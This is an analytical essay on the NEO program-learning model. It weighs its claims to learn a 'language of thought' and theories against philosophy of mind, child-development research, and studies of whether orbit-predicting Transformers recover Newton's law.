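The philosophical view is Fodor's language of thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the complex expressions of this mental language have parts and a grammar, and mental processes respond only to that grammatical structure. The idea was popular in the late Middle Ages, and Fodor revived it in a 1975 book. According to the entry, he argued that the best scientific theories of psychology already assumed such a language, which was a good reason to believe it exists.

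Most of the support comes from two features of thought. Thought is productive, meaning people can keep forming new thoughts, and systematic, meaning the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* gives Fodor's example: anyone who can grasp that John loves Mary can also grasp that Mary loves John. This makes sense if the mind builds both thoughts from "John", "Mary" and "x loves y", but would be a coincidence if it stored each thought whole. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor took an argument that the linguist Noam Chomsky had made about language and applied it to thought.

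Baek and colleagues describe NEO's codebook as the vocabulary of a learned language of thought. The order of the symbols serves as its grammar, and the executor gives the symbols their meaning. NEO is somewhat productive, since it explains GridWorld moves with longer programs than any in training. It is less systematic, because a program is a flat list of symbols that take no arguments, unlike "loves" in "x loves y". Suppose an operation moves one of two objects into the other's row. "Align the first with the second" and "align the second with the first" are related in the same way as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but NEO would need a separate symbol for each, with no link between them.

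NEO also doesn't reason in its language. It infers a program and runs it, but it has no procedure for deriving one program from another, or for working out, without running it, that "left, right" changes nothing. The language would be better described as "a language of instructions".

### Children as scientists

Psychologists call the view that children learn like small scientists the "theory theory". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that by age four, children can infer causal structure in the physical, biological and psychological world, and can discover variables they haven't observed. In the chapter *Causal Models and Cognitive Development* (2021), Gopnik, one of the view's main proponents, says that developmental psychology, machine learning and the philosophy of science are working on the same problem.

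Baek and colleagues claim that young children's explanations have reusable parts, citing a 2025 article by Dautriche and Chemla on compositional abilities in one-year-olds. In *The development of compositionality in language and thought* (2026), Dautriche summarises evidence that infants begin to understand combinations of words in their second year. She regards function application (applying an operation to something to get a result) as the key computation behind compositionality and argues that it appears in the first year.

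*Function composition in human infants* describes an experiment that resembles NEO's task. Forty-eight 15-month-olds watched a tool with two handles. One handle changed the kind of object inside the tool, and the other duplicated the object. The infants looked longer when the result didn't match the handle, a sign that they had learned what each handle did. They also spontaneously combined the two functions. In *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood*, Piantadosi and Aslin (2016) found that children aged three and a half to four and a half could predict the combined result of two new functions more often than chance, without training on the combination.

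These studies support only part of the comparison with NEO. The infants could see which handle went with which change, so they learned the functions first and combined them afterwards. NEO often has to infer the functions from before-and-after pairs that show only the combined result.

The evidence on infants is also mixed. CORDIS's *How do babies combine mental representations*, a summary of an EU research project, reports no evidence of compositionality in infants before they know the relevant words. There is also some doubt about how much young children behave like scientists. In *Certain to be surprised*, Goddu and Walker ran three experiments with children aged two to five and concluded that the preference for novel causal outcomes develops during early childhood. If children were experimenters from the start, one would expect them to have this preference already, because unfamiliar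 results teach them the most.

Even if the theory theory is right, it is an awkward model for NEO because it concerns children who act. The research behind it tested whether children could infer causes from statistics and from interventions, which are changes made deliberately to see what follows. In *The development of human causal learning and reasoning* (2024), a review that Baek and colleagues cite, Goddu and Gopnik distinguish between learning causes from one's own actions, from other people's actions, and from events in which nobody acts, as when the wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. They attribute causal reasoning about the third kind only to humans over the age of four. NEO never acts, so on this account it has to learn from the kind of evidence that children master last.

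### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Goddu and Gopnik agree with the NEO researchers that prediction is not enough. A person can predict the next letter in "ABCABCABCA" without knowing why or how anyone is producing the sequence. This example doesn't show whether neural networks that predict very accurately also lack the rule behind their predictions.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for unfamiliar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). They then trained the network further to give the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

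F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the network had been using something like this law all along, it should have needed few examples. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

Next, they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and looked for the formula that best matched its answers in each of five samples. They found five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), but not Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

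The force test was harsh in one respect, because the force depends on the planet's own mass, which the network could hardly infer from positions. That mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. Still, a network that used Newton's law should at least have produced forces that weaken with the square of the distance, but three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all.

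Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it often allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. The networks seemed to have kept only as much of the board as they needed to predict legal moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the design of the orbit network was largely to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code. The network therefore had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation, with noise added during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the network received,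 then measured how well they could read two kinds of quantity from its internal values:

| Past positions | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Gravitational force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse and continued it, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. With two positions, it computed forces. The mechanics suggest why. For a short time step Δt,

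r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_previous + a · Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. A network that has only the two latest positions can predict the next one by working out that pull.

Liu and colleagues trained both versions only to predict, so prediction can lead a network to a law if the design makes the law an easy solution. But the ellipse-fitting version predicted more accurately, and a researcher who judged by prediction error alone would have picked it. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model. Their test was also easier to pass than that of Vafa and colleagues. It shows that the force is present in the network's internal values, whereas the earlier test checked whether a network would use the force in a new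 task.

The two studies support the claim that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee understanding the rule, but they don't show that a network needs a different training goal. NEO's results don't show this either, because NEO and the single-code baselines have the same main training goal, which is to reproduce the second scene. NEO's advantage came from its design, especially its sequence of steps drawn from a shared codebook.

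### A moved cup and its possible causes

In the Spider's Web example, a cup has changed place. Suppose it stands on a plain white table that fills the whole picture, and the cup is further left in the second scene. NEO would explain the change with the same program, "left", whether the cup was pushed, the table was tilted or the camera was shifted.

Goddu and Gopnik define a causal relation by what would happen under a change: one thing causes another if changing the first would make a difference to the second. By that standard, the three cases differ:

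| What happened | NEO's program | If the table had been level | If the camera had stayed still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pushed the cup | left | The cup still ends up further left | The cup still ends up further left |
| The table tilted | left | The cup stays where it was | The cup still ends up further left |
| The camera shifted | left | The cup still appears further left | The cup stays where it was |

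The program is the same in every row, so it can't contain the information in the last two columns. It records the change without specifying its cause.

More detailed scenes would help somewhat. With two cups on a patterned table, a push would usually move one cup, a tilt would move both, and the pattern would show when the camera had shifted. NEO might then learn "one cup moves", "both cups move" and "everything moves" as separate symbols. These symbols would describe the scenes better, but they wouldn't connect the movement of both cups with the angle of the table.

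The same problem affects the example of a theory that opens Baek and colleagues' BabyTheorist paper, a drawing in which people watch objects fall, arrive at a theory of gravity and use it to explain orbits. Given pairs that show an apple on a tree and then on the ground, NEO could learn an operation that moves apples down. A theory of gravity should also help explain why the other apples are still on the tree. But NEO's programs have no "if", so they can't express the condition that an apple falls when nothing holds it up.

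Some of what people would call a theory may be in the executor instead. To solve BabyTheorist tasks, NEO has to learn moves that shift an object by its own width, whatever that width is. Such a move is a general rule about objects, shared by every program that uses it. In ordinary usage, the word "theory" fits this shared stock of operations better than it fits a single program. Newton's theory, for example, is the law that covers all the planets, and the path of one planet is an application of it. The BabyTheorist paper comes closer to this usage when it describes a "theory system" that a learner keeps extending.

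### What would have happened otherwise?

Baek and colleagues call the results of replacing one of NEO's symbols "counterfactual execution traces". Counterfactual reasoning in the causal sense means changing one thing and working out everything that follows. NEO changes one step in a description and carries out the remaining steps as before.

The difference matters when one event causes another. Suppose a cup slides left off the edge of a table and drops to the floor, and NEO explains this as "left, down". If the cup had moved right instead, towards the middle of the table, it would have stayed on the table. But if a user replaces "left" with "right" to predict this, NEO would still apply "down" and try to place the cup below the tabletop, because the program lists the slide and the fall as separate steps without recording that the fall depended on the slide.

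In GridWorld this problem doesn't arise, because no hidden step causes a later one. If NEO has found the right steps, replacing "down" with "up" gives the same scene that the researchers' generator would have produced. The word "counterfactual" is therefore defensible in GridWorld, where the hidden program causes the change. Outside GridWorld, users would need to know which events depend on which, and NEO doesn't learn this.

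Even without such dependence, NEO's answer may be wrong because several programs can produce the same change. For example, two quarter turns of a photograph have the same effect as a horizontal flip followed by a vertical flip. No transfer test can distinguish these two programs, because they agree on every picture. But without its last step, the first program would leave the photograph on its side, and the second would leave a mirror image. A perfect transfer score therefore shows that a program has the right overall effect, but not that its steps are the ones that took place.

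### A theory in a minimal sense

Baek and colleagues don't claim that NEO finds causes. They concede that its symbols may not match causal factors, and in the BabyTheorist paper they leave the link to discovering causal mechanisms for later work.

The best defence of the word "theory" is to use it in a minimal sense, in which a learner has a theory if it has extracted operations from some cases and can reuse and recombine them to account for others. Kepler described the shape of the planets' orbits without explaining it, and few people would deny that he had a theory of planetary motion. Unlike a fitted ellipse, NEO's operations can also be combined to explain changes that were not in the training data.

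Another advantage of the minimal sense is that researchers can measure it and models can fail to meet it. The single-code baselines didn't have theories of GridWorld in this sense. Neither did NEO when a heavy length penalty made it store composites, and NEO fell far short with several objects. The definition is useful to researchers because it distinguishes these cases, even if philosophers would require more.

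But the minimal sense drops part of the original argument, in which Baek and colleagues required explanations to be explicit. In the BabyTheorist paper, they treat high scores as behavioural evidence of theory learning and allow the theories to be implicit in a network's weights. A Transformer that passed all eight levels would then count as a theory learner even if nobody could find a program inside it. That is reasonable for a benchmark, which can only score answers, but it makes readable programs like NEO's one possible way to form a theory rather than a requirement.

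The minimal sense of "theory" also weakens the comparison with children. In Gopnik's account, children learn what makes things happen, so they know what to change to get a different result. A learner could score perfectly on transfer and still not know whether to steady the table or the camera. "Reusable descriptions of change" would be a more exact name for what NEO learns.
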